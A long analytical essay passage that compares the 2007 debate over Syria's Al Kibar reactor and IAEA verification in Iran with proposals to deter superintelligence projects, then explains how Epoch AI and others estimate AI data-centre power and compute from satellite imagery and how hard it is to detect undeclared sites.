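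Cheney argued that an American strike would make the region safer and show that the United States was serious about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. On 17 June 2007, President George W. Bush asked whether any of his other advisers agreed, and nobody raised a hand. Abrams wanted Israel to bomb the reactor instead, because he thought Israel needed to restore its credibility after its 2006 war in Lebanon.

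Supporters of a strike also argued that waiting for proof was dangerous. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman (2011), in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat*, cite the surprise in Iraq in 1991 and write that foolproof evidence usually arrives "only when it is too late". Iraq in 2003 is the obvious counterexample, but the government was wrong then about whether the weapons existed, whereas in 2007 it had photographs of the reactor.

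Gates feared that Syria would retaliate and start a new war in the Middle East. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bob Gates and Israel*, which is critical of Gates, the Israelis replied that if everyone kept quiet, Syria could avoid humiliation by pretending that nothing had happened. CIA analysts also expected President Bashar al-Assad to go to war if the United States bombed the reactor. Michael Hayden, the agency's director, later told Ynetnews that Dagan had been right about Assad's restraint and his own analysts wrong. This gives Dagan slightly too much credit, because the analysts were predicting Assad's response to an American attack, and he actually faced an Israeli one that neither Israel nor the United States publicly acknowledged at the time.

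### The case for going public and demanding inspections

Gates and Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, wanted to start with diplomacy. Under the plan Abrams describes, the United States would give the IAEA its evidence and publish it at a dramatic meeting of the agency's board, then demand immediate inspections and a halt to construction. If Syria refused, the United States would go to the UN Security Council. If the Council did nothing, a strike would remain possible.

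Bush chose this plan. In his memoir, quoted by Ynetnews, he says that bombing a country without warning or a published justification would have caused "severe blowback". He told the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify an attack unless his intelligence agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program". The agencies had only low confidence that it was. In June, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Book excerpt*, Bush told Olmert that the CIA could not find a team working on a warhead. Olmert replied that there might be one inside Syria's secretive Scientific Studies and Research Center.

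The Iraq war made this gap in the evidence matter more. Abrams writes that Bush expected the low-confidence judgement to leak if he ordered a strike, and agrees that it would have. Abrams considers this a reasonable argument against an American strike, but says it does not explain why Bush also urged Israel not to attack.

Abrams, who opposed the plan, argued that once the United States announced what it knew, Syria could put a kindergarten beside the reactor, which would rule out bombing it. He also expected Russia to protect Syria in the Security Council.

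Bush telephoned Olmert on 13 July to tell him of the decision. Abrams recalls that Olmert said at once that he could not accept it and that Israel would act. In Bush's account, Olmert began by asking him to bomb the site.

### The case for waiting

None of Bush's advisers seems to have argued for leaving the reactor alone, but there was a reasonable technical case for taking more time. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. If Al Kibar made about 6.4 kilograms in a year of continuous running, it would have needed about 15 months to make 8 kilograms. Syria would then have had to let the fuel cool and extract the plutonium in a plant that nobody had found, so a few months' delay in 2007 would not have given it a bomb.

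Waiting would also have produced better evidence, first heat from the reactor and later krypton-85 from reprocessing. But a strike would have become more dangerous to people living downstream just as the evidence improved.

Almost everyone involved in Israel agreed that the country had to destroy the reactor before it started operating, and the dispute was mainly about timing. The Hudson Institute's *Red Light Green Light*, which draws on a book by the journalist Yaakov Katz, reports that Olmert suspected his defence minister, Ehud Barak, of wanting to delay until an official report on the Lebanon war forced Olmert from office. Barak told Katz that Olmert was set on attacking and took little interest in the details.

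### Mohamed ElBaradei's objection

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, criticised the United States and Israel for withholding their evidence until April 2008. He said that Israel's use of force was "undermining the due process of verification". In June he told the agency's board that Israel had acted before inspectors could establish the facts. He also stressed that Syria had been obliged to report any reactor it was building.

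His objection is strong on practical grounds. In July 2007, inspectors with access could have walked into an almost finished reactor and seen the steel liner and fuel channels. After the strike, they needed nineteen years and an excavation to be certain of what had been there. Iran's delegation to the IAEA says that a deputy head of the agency acknowledged in September 2026 that past attacks had impeded access to sites in Syria, though Iran has an obvious interest in making that point.

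Spector and Cohen set out the case against going to the IAEA. Israel would have had reason to fear that Syria would copy Iran by delaying inspections, removing evidence and insisting that the site was peaceful. Israel might also have exposed its sources, and Syria would have defended the site more heavily. In 2008 Syria took 52 days to admit inspectors after the IAEA asked for a visit. A similar delay in 2007 would have used up most of the two months that Israel believed it had.

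Syria's later behaviour only partly supports this reply, because by then Syria was hiding a ruin rather than an intact reactor. Before the strike, it could have removed the reactor only by dismantling it. That would have achieved much of what Israel wanted, and satellites would probably have seen the work. The more serious danger was that Syria would finish the reactor while diplomats argued over access.

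Even an inspection that established what the building was might not have satisfied Israel, because Olmert wanted the reactor gone. Syria could have admitted to the reactor, accepted safeguards and asked to keep it. Israel had already shown in 1981 that it would not rely on safeguards, when it bombed Osiraq, an Iraqi research reactor declared to the IAEA.

The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack on Osiraq, whereas no Arab government except Syria's complained about the 2007 raid on Al Kibar. Clawson and Schenker (2008), in *Syria's Reactor*, took this as a sign that the world had become less confident in the IAEA's ability to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Spector and Cohen were more cautious, noting that silence also lets a government avoid taking sides and that Syria had few friends.

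### What the 2026 findings settle

The IAEA confirmed in 2026 that Israel had bombed a reactor, and the discovery of the fuel plant weakens one of the reasons for American doubt in 2007. The finished fuel rods make it more plausible that the reactor was close to starting, as Israel feared. But if Syria made the rods after 2007, the reactor was further from starting than Israel believed.

The findings do not show what would have happened if the United States had gone to the IAEA in July 2007. They also do not show what Assad intended, and Bush said he needed his agencies' support on that point.

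Israel's strike destroyed the reactor but left the rest of the programme hidden, a drawback that neither side discussed much at the time. Syria's uranium metal stayed outside safeguards until 2026, through a civil war in which armed groups held large parts of the country. Inspectors given full access in 2007 might have traced the fuel back to the plant that made it, though Syria might have shown them only the reactor.

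### What the IAEA lost sight of in Iran

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites that the IAEA had been inspecting, so the effect on verification is easier to measure than in Syria. Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. This contains up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs at 25 kilograms each if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to the Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

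The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but they also ended those checks. By September 2026 the IAEA had been without continuity of knowledge of the uranium for more than a year, and it had still not regained it in November. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* quotes an earlier report in which the agency said it could give no information on the stock's "size, composition or whereabouts". According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the IAEA and Western governments believe that most of the uranium is intact. They are relying on judgement because they no longer have a current measurement, as they did before the attacks.

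Satellites have shown the damage well. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, examined images from late 2025. At Natanz, Iran had spread at least 19 cooling units around the complex, probably to protect them from another attack, so they were not cooling anything. Soil still blocked the tunnel entrances at Fordow. At Isfahan, where much of the 60 per cent enriched uranium is thought to be, one tunnel entrance appeared open on 20 November 2025, behind new barriers that could stop a cruise missile from flying straight in. The barriers suggest that Iran keeps something valuable there, but images cannot show whether it is the uranium, a new enrichment plant or both.

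The uranium itself is a very small target. Iran stored it as uranium hexafluoride, and a solid block of that compound containing 440.9 kilograms of uranium would take up about 130 litres, less than a full bathtub. Iran has to keep it in separate cylinders, partly to prevent a chain reaction, but a few trucks could still carry them all.

In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the Iranian facilities that the June 2025 attacks had not affected. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that a new agreement between the United States and Iran gave inspectors access, but days earlier Iran's deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to admit them, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026).

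By November 2026 inspectors had still not entered the bombed sites. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks, and complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming his country for the disruption would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that nothing technical prevented inspectors from returning.

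Both sides are partly right, because the bombing interrupted the inspections and Iran's refusal has kept them from resuming. The IAEA's record was already incomplete before June 2025, since Iran had for several years not let the agency view its camera recordings of centrifuge manufacturing. But the agency knew how much highly enriched uranium Iran had declared, and where it was. ElBaradei's objection therefore applies more strongly here than at Al Kibar, where there were no inspections to interrupt. Supporters of the strikes can answer that, as far as anyone knows, Iran also lost the plants it would have used to enrich the uranium further.

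### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a similar use of force against AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They worry about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that built it first might dominate all the others or lose control of it. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded.

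*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, for a situation in which states sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone. The name is modelled on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin with espionage and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. If every state expects this response, each should be deterred from trying. The paper argues that AI projects are so easy to sabotage that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

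For the threat to work, a rival has to discover the project and recognise it as the dangerous kind in time. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve their successors. From outside, chips doing this work could look the same as chips serving customers. Their proposal relies on spies to find out more, much as Israel relied on Mossad's photographs at Al Kibar.

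Mistakes would weaken the threat as well as cause unnecessary damage. Suppose that rivals sabotage a forbidden project with probability d and wrongly sabotage a permitted one with probability f, and that sabotage costs the victim L. A state that breaks the rule then increases its expected loss by only

(d − f) × L.

If d is 80 per cent and f is 10 per cent, obeying lowers a state's expected loss by 0.7L. If rivals are so suspicious that f rises to 60 per cent, obeying lowers it by only 0.2L, so the state gains little safety.

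Jason Ross Arnold's main criticism in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is the observation problem. Rivals that watch chips and data centres may miss progress from better algorithms, and may mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one and start a conflict. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development, argues that a recursion would be a poor trigger because rivals might have too little time to respond once it began. He favours an earlier trigger.

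In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer critics by arguing that deterrence can work without a perfectly clear line or complete information, and that the alternatives are worse. Cold War deterrence did tolerate much uncertainty, but it mostly concerned the use of weapons that both sides knew existed, and a nuclear attack would have been unmistakable. MAIM requires a state to judge what a rival is about to build, which is closer to Bush's problem in 2007. He had photographs from inside the reactor and still did not think he could justify an attack, because his agencies could not confirm what the reactor was for.

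The right time to strike would also be harder to judge. Israel knew that the reactor could not make plutonium until Syria loaded fuel, and a strike before then would destroy the only known means of making it. An AI project has no equally clear starting point, and if the developer has already copied a trained model to another site, bombing the data centre will not destroy that copy. *Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests greater openness and inspections between rivals, which would reduce the guesswork but require the kind of consent that Syria withheld.

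## Measuring known AI data centres from above

Satellite images show much more about a known AI data centre than about a known centrifuge plant. The data centre's cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where an analyst can count it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, uses such counts to estimate the power and computing capacity of 99 sites, most in the United States.

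### Dating construction and recognising equipment

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers follow each building through a series of images. Free Sentinel-2 images are good enough to show when land was cleared and when a roof was completed. To examine the equipment, Epoch AI buys images from companies such as Vantor and Airbus. Pixels of 30 centimetres or less are best, because the power estimate can depend on how many fans each cooling unit has.

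From above, the hall that holds the chips looks like any other large, flat roof, so Epoch AI looks for three kinds of equipment around it. Cooling units are boxes with round fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, are plain boxes in a row beside the building. In the United States, a substation, which lowers the voltage of grid electricity, is typically an open grey yard of transformers and cables. In China, it is often inside a building, with only the cables visible.

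A warehouse or factory seldom has all three, but a nearby substation can mislead an analyst. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 study of two sites, warns that the substation may belong to a neighbour. The data centre may also draw its power from a plant outside the image.

### From fans to chips

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group concentrates on cooling because it often has little other information about a site's power. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, its size, and the number and width of its fans. The researchers then calculate

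IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the most power that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimates the whole site's power demand by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and by 1.4 for most others.

Dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the memory, networking and other equipment, gives the number of chips. Multiplying that by each chip's rated speed gives the site's computing capacity, which Epoch AI expresses in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in low-precision 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most leading training runs use. This is a theoretical maximum, and real programs run more slowly.

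### One site worked through: Meta Eagle Mountain

Meta has a data centre at Eagle Mountain in Utah. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* puts its IT power at 133 megawatts and its capacity at about 151,000 H100-equivalents, and assumes that it uses Nvidia's B300 chips.

The conversion can be reconstructed from another Meta site, at Aiken. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* gives that site 129 megawatts, 58,300 B300 chips and 147,000 H100-equivalents. Each B300 therefore accounts for about 2.21 kilowatts and 2.52 H100-equivalents. At the same rates, Eagle Mountain would have

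133,000 ÷ 2.21 ≈ 60,000 chips, and 60,000 × 2.52 ≈ 151,000 H100-equivalents.

Satellite images supplied the construction dates and showed that the site uses dry coolers, which blow outside air over pipes of warm liquid. Epoch AI also used regulatory filings and an announcement by Meta. It chose the B300 based on which chips were available at the time, and the chip count depends heavily on that choice. At another site, Epoch AI allows about 1.39 kilowatts for each H100. At that rate, Eagle Mountain's 133 megawatts would support only about 96,000 H100s, and nothing outside the buildings would look different.

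Moving fans were the best evidence that the site was running. Many satellite cameras record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart, so a turning blade is in a different place in each colour and leaves coloured smears in the combined picture. On 8 September 2025 the smears appeared on only a few fans, and construction equipment still surrounded the two buildings, so Epoch AI concluded that Meta was testing them. An image from early May 2026 shows cars parked at the entrances and smears on many fans.

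Epoch AI dates the start of operation to 7 December 2025, but it got this date by counting 90 days forward from the September image. It had no sharp image from the nearly eight months between September and May, so the real date could be weeks or months earlier or later.

Turning fans don't show how hard the chips are working. Epoch AI says average power consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, which would be about 80 to 106 megawatts at Eagle Mountain.

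### Why the cooling estimate can be wrong by a factor of two

The heat a cooling unit removes depends on conditions that an image doesn't record. A dry cooler removes heat roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between the liquid in its pipes and the air outside. If the liquid arrives at 45 °C, the unit removes about twice as much heat when the air is at 25 °C as when it is at 35 °C. The unit also removes more heat when its fans run faster, but a still image seldom shows their speed. Designers choose different temperatures and fan speeds for similar-looking units.

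Epoch AI therefore warns that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice its model's figure. At Eagle Mountain, that would put the IT power between 67 and 266 megawatts, equivalent to about 76,000 to 302,000 H100s if the site uses B300 chips. Epoch AI has not seen errors this large in practice, and estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 per cent of the time. For Eagle Mountain, that range is 95 to 186 megawatts.

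At some sites, a permit, a company filing or a published figure provides a check on the estimate:

| Site | Estimate from cooling equipment | Figure from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha, one building | 210.5 MW of cooling, from 7 towers with two fans each | About 212 MW of cooling, from the water flow in a permit |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, September 2025 | About 200 MW, from 121 chillers | About 210 MW for servers, or 239 MW with other IT equipment |
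| Colossus 1, Memphis | 200 to 500 MW | 300 MW |

The Omaha permit confirms that Epoch AI can estimate cooling capacity from fans, but it doesn't test the next step, estimating computing power from that capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building an IT power of only 79 megawatts, so the cooling towers could remove more than twice as much heat as the computers are thought to produce.

The Colossus 2 figures are a better test of that step. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* compares its estimate from the chiller count with a filing by SpaceX, which said the first group of about 110,000 chips had "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the servers alone and adds 14 per cent for other equipment. The estimate from the image was therefore 16 per cent too low if that reading is right, or 5 per cent too low if SpaceX's figure already included the other equipment.

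At every site where Epoch AI had a reference value, its estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. But the researchers had adjusted the model using the same reference data after finding larger errors, so it will probably be somewhat less accurate at new sites.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers noticed the mistake because that was far too much for a building of that size, but they might have missed a smaller one. The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside.

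### Buildings that only look finished

Outside equipment is a better guide to a site's size than to when it starts operating. In Abilene, Texas, Crusoe is building eight halls that Oracle equips for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described the first two as probably fully operational, based on an image from 26 September 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now dates the second hall's operation to 24 December, partly because the September image shows trucks and construction equipment still beside it.

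Epoch AI had expected the next two halls to be running by 1 April 2026. They looked complete on 24 March, although fewer cars were parked there than at the first two. On 22 April Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were in operation at Abilene, enough for only two halls. Epoch AI then moved the expected date to late May, according to its *Changelog*.

In September 2026 Oracle said it had delivered six halls totalling 618 megawatts, or 103 each. This matches Epoch AI's figure, but Crusoe had already reported 103 megawatts per hall, so the agreement is mostly between Oracle and Crusoe. Epoch AI's range of 139 to 190 megawatts for the total power of each hall, including cooling, better reflects the uncertainty. It draws on six sources, some based on images and others on reported figures.

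The latest sharp image is from July, so Epoch AI counts the last two halls as operational from 1 November based on how long an earlier hall took to finish. About 255,000 of the site's 1,019,000 H100-equivalents depend on this construction forecast.

Analysts sometimes mistake a building's purpose. Epoch AI had assumed that several buildings at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio would contain AI chips. An industry expert familiar with the project said they were for other computing, and Epoch AI cut its forecast for the site from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

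### Checking company claims at Ajman and Memphis

In October 2024 Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100-megawatt site in Ajman. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's statements with free Sentinel-2 images and sharper ones from Google Earth, taken between May 2024 and November 2025.

The first statement was accurate. Khazna said on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the previous day shows the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed earth. An image from November shows that the strip was the start of a road.

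On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows bare ground on the site of the building's eastern part. Steel might conceivably have gone up in between, but images from late May and June show workers still covering the foundations with what was probably concrete. In August the metal frame was nearly finished at best. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that the announcement was premature, but accepted that Khazna might have meant something else by "steel structures".

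Khazna had also said that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but the roof was still under construction in November 2025. The images confirmed a delay that Khazna had partly admitted in April, when it gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase.

At Colossus in Memphis, built by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), the dispute was about gas turbines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. The study calls this a clear violation. The photographs were taken from an aeroplane on a flight arranged for the purpose, not from a satellite.

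After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received a permit for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from 19 October 2025 shows 12. The study argues that satellite images could have revealed the original excess, which is plausible because analysts could count the turbines in the October image. But an image can show only how many turbines there are, so someone has to compare that number with a permit to decide whether it is legal.

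The same image shows a third substation, about the same size as one to which the local utility had assigned 150 megawatts. The study inferred that the third could also supply 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's own statements. Without the utility's figure for the other substation, the size of the third would have been hard to convert into megawatts.

Counting turbines also doesn't show how much they run, but measuring their pollution can help. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite to measure emissions from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2.

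### What thermal images add

An optical image shows where the cooling equipment is, and a sharp enough thermal image might show which parts of it are working. In December 2025 SatVu, the British company whose first thermal satellite failed in 2023, released a picture of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. A bitcoin mine is a building full of computers that earn digital currency by doing repetitive calculations. According to the Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the picture has 3.5-metre pixels and probably dates from 2023. SatVu didn't name the mine, but the largest in Rockdale uses about 700 megawatts.

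SatVu said that the heat from chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the site were active. This is plausible, since many of these objects are larger than a pixel. But SatVu sells such images, and a proper test would compare the image with the mine's electricity records for the same hour.

SatVu goes further in its advertisement *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026). It tells investors that thermal images can reveal when a data centre starts operating, often "days or weeks" before it is announced, and that monitoring continues regardless of the weather. However, cloud blocks thermal infrared, and SatVu had no working thermal satellite when it published this in January. Its replacement satellite, HotSat-2, launched on 30 March. The advertisement's example is the Rockdale picture, which shows a single moment and so can't demonstrate that SatVu detected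 a site starting up.

The picture is also of a bitcoin mine, though SatVu calls it a data centre. A mine and an AI data centre that use the same amount of power give off practically the same heat, so heat alone can't distinguish them. Both may also have long rows of cooling equipment beside a large substation. Backup generators might distinguish them, because a bitcoin mine can stop when the power fails, whereas an AI company with customers usually wants its chips to keep running.

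Independent work with lower-resolution satellites is at an early stage. Daniel Friedland and Tracey Holloway of the University of Wisconsin–Madison examined a data centre in Atlanta using Landsat 8 images from the first five months of 2022. Their poster, published by HAQAST, a NASA-supported research team, shows that the building was warmer than its surroundings. They describe the work as exploratory and had not yet studied how the heat of several data centres changed over time. Sunshine could also explain a warm roof.

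A much larger study, led by Andrea Marinoni of the University of Cambridge, has the same difficulty. According to Fortune (2026), it found that land temperatures around more than 6,000 data centres had risen by about 2 °C on average, and by up to 9 °C in some places. Uptime Institute, which advises the data-centre industry, notes that the study implicitly attributes the warming to waste heat from cooling systems.

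The blogger Andy Masley objects that satellites measure surface temperature, and that a new roof is hotter than the field it replaced, even if the building is empty. This is a strong objection to using the 2 °C figure as evidence of computing. Comparing each data centre with a warehouse built nearby at the same time, or with itself before and after the chips were switched on, would separate the heat from computing from the effect of the new roof much better.

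### What the outside does not reveal about the computing

The Federation of American Scientists cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz's argument from late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about a data centre's power use or the number and type of its chips. Epoch AI's results suggest that this was too pessimistic about power capacity, at least at large sites with visible cooling, but counting and identifying the chips is still a serious problem.

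Epoch AI assigns 79 megawatts to each of Google's three finished buildings at Omaha, but estimates their computing capacities at 40,000, 48,000 and 111,000 H100-equivalents because it assumes that Google put newer, more efficient chips in the later buildings. In November 2026, Epoch AI revised its figures for a Huawei site at Wuhu in China. It barely changed the power, from 199 to 197 megawatts, but cut the computing capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents because it had changed its assumptions about the chips.

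Satellite images also cannot show how many racks are empty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia where moving fans, water vapour and parked cars indicated that buildings were operating, but to estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI used a report that about 76 per cent of the racks in the area were occupied. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images taken before the roof goes on might show how many rows of racks a building is designed for, but they would not show how many racks the owner later filled.

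The owner of the chips may also be a guess. The data-centre company QTS is building a site next to Meta's in Utah. Epoch AI's *QTS Eagle Mountain* forecasts that it will have 304 megawatts of IT power by the second half of 2027. An image from May 2026 shows a finished roof and concrete pads where the chillers have yet to be installed. Epoch AI lists both the owner and the user of the chips as "Meta (speculative)".

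At Colossus 1, the user changed with no obvious sign outside. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity there, which it put at more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* assumes that Anthropic had started using the site by 1 June. An image from 15 June shows no major changes since February apart from some solar panels.

The image also doesn't show whether Anthropic is using the chips to train a model, run experiments or answer users' questions. If it is training, nothing visible from above identifies the model. An outsider would have to learn that from Anthropic, from someone who works there or from checks inside the building.

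## Searching for undeclared AI data centres

Epoch AI's researchers choose candidate data centres from public sources and earlier research, so they usually know where a data centre is before they examine it from above. An undeclared data centre may not appear in these sources. No treaty on AI computing exists yet, but most proposals for one depend on finding undeclared sites.

Even a data centre that nobody has tried to hide can be hard to find. Epoch AI told 404 Media that some sites are so obscure that its researchers will find no news, rumours or database entries about them. It also said that the many sites under 100 megawatts could together provide a significant amount of computing.

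Without an address, an analyst has to search among all of a country's buildings. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. Because real targets are rare, even an accurate test would produce mostly false alarms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

### Joshua Clymer's classifier

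In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a classifier for recognising data centres in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the classifier found every data centre in its test with a capacity above 10 megawatts but missed four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

Those four were the only sites below 10 megawatts in the sample, and none was larger than 3.2 megawatts, so the program could start to fail at any size between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Four sites are also too few to rule out chance. A program that finds 40 per cent of small data centres would miss all four about 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴).

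How much the perfect score above 10 megawatts proves depends on the number of sites tested, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not give. If a program has found all n sites in a test, the highest miss rate m that is still plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level, satisfies

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05.

The value of m is about 26 per cent for 10 sites, about 10 per cent for 30 and about 3 per cent for 100.

Koopmanschap and Barten also do not describe Clymer's images or training method, or say how many other buildings the program flagged by mistake. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate how many buildings it would wrongly flag across a whole country. The test sites were known data centres with known power capacities, so the result is weak evidence about sites whose owners want to hide them.

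Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure rests on Clymer's test alone. They argue, fairly, that a single study is enough to show that detection is possible at that size, but other researchers have already begun to treat the figure as established. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) cites them for the claim that sites above about 10 megawatts are "readily detectable via satellite", so that claim also depends on Clymer's test.

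### From 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten consider how a data centre's appearance changes with its size, assuming that each H100-equivalent needs roughly 1 kilowatt. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, use a higher figure for the largest size. They estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts each, including servers and network equipment.

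| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Possible lookalikes | Can satellites find it if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 150 MW | Very large cooling plant | About 50 US industrial sites, plus large data centres and bitcoin mines | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus mines and factories | Mostly |
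| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 1,325 to 30,000 data centres worldwide, plus about 180,000 US buildings with central chillers | No |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide, plus about 2.5 million US buildings with similar units | No |

The data-centre counts come from a 2023 estimate that probably missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. The counts also leave out anything built since then. The estimate had no figure for 1 megawatt, so the range in that row gives only the lowest and highest possible numbers. The US government has also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts.

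For a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, the best clue is more cooling equipment than a building of its size would normally need. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, but removing their 10 megawatts of heat usually takes a row of tall cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Among American commercial buildings, 43 per cent of those larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. But that 3 per cent is still well over 100,000 buildings, so an analyst has to distinguish large arrays of cooling equipment on the ground from the small towers on some office roofs.

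Some AI data centres don't fit this description. Meta's 133-megawatt site at Eagle Mountain uses dry coolers, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside. A search for cooling towers could miss sites far larger than 10 megawatts.

A 1-megawatt site typically has air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad, but so do hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has the same outdoor air-conditioning equipment as a small shop or office. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from an angle, but they too can photograph only the outside, and they need permission to fly over.

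The amount of visible cooling depends on power use, so more efficient chips let more computing fit below the 10-megawatt limit. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's B300 uses about 0.88 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 10 megawatts supports about 11,400 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

Better algorithms could matter more, because they reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. According to Parshall, algorithms currently become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a project that now needs 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. If an agreement slowed efficiency gains to 50 per cent a year, each tenfold drop would take nearly six years.

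### If the owner hides the site

If a site's owner is actively hiding it, Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records as only partly effective at detecting 100,000 H100-equivalents and ineffective at detecting 10,000. They think it would be difficult to hide 100,000, but conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They describe their own assessment as very uncertain and say that researchers have not studied concealment enough.

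Owners who expect infrared imaging can plan for it, as they can for other kinds of imaging, although Wasil and colleagues considered it particularly promising for detecting concealed data centres. At Al Kibar, Syria hid several features that analysts expected a reactor to have. Sensors that detect vibrations from cooling equipment might help with underground sites, but somebody has to place them nearby, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for finding an unknown one.

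Hiding a large data centre also makes it harder to run. Teague and colleagues studied whether somebody could train a large model on the seabed. They found that power and cooling were manageable, but maintenance was a severe obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would have a fault about every half hour. Teague and colleagues consider an underwater site less likely than an underground or disguised one, and expect it to be easiest to detect during construction.

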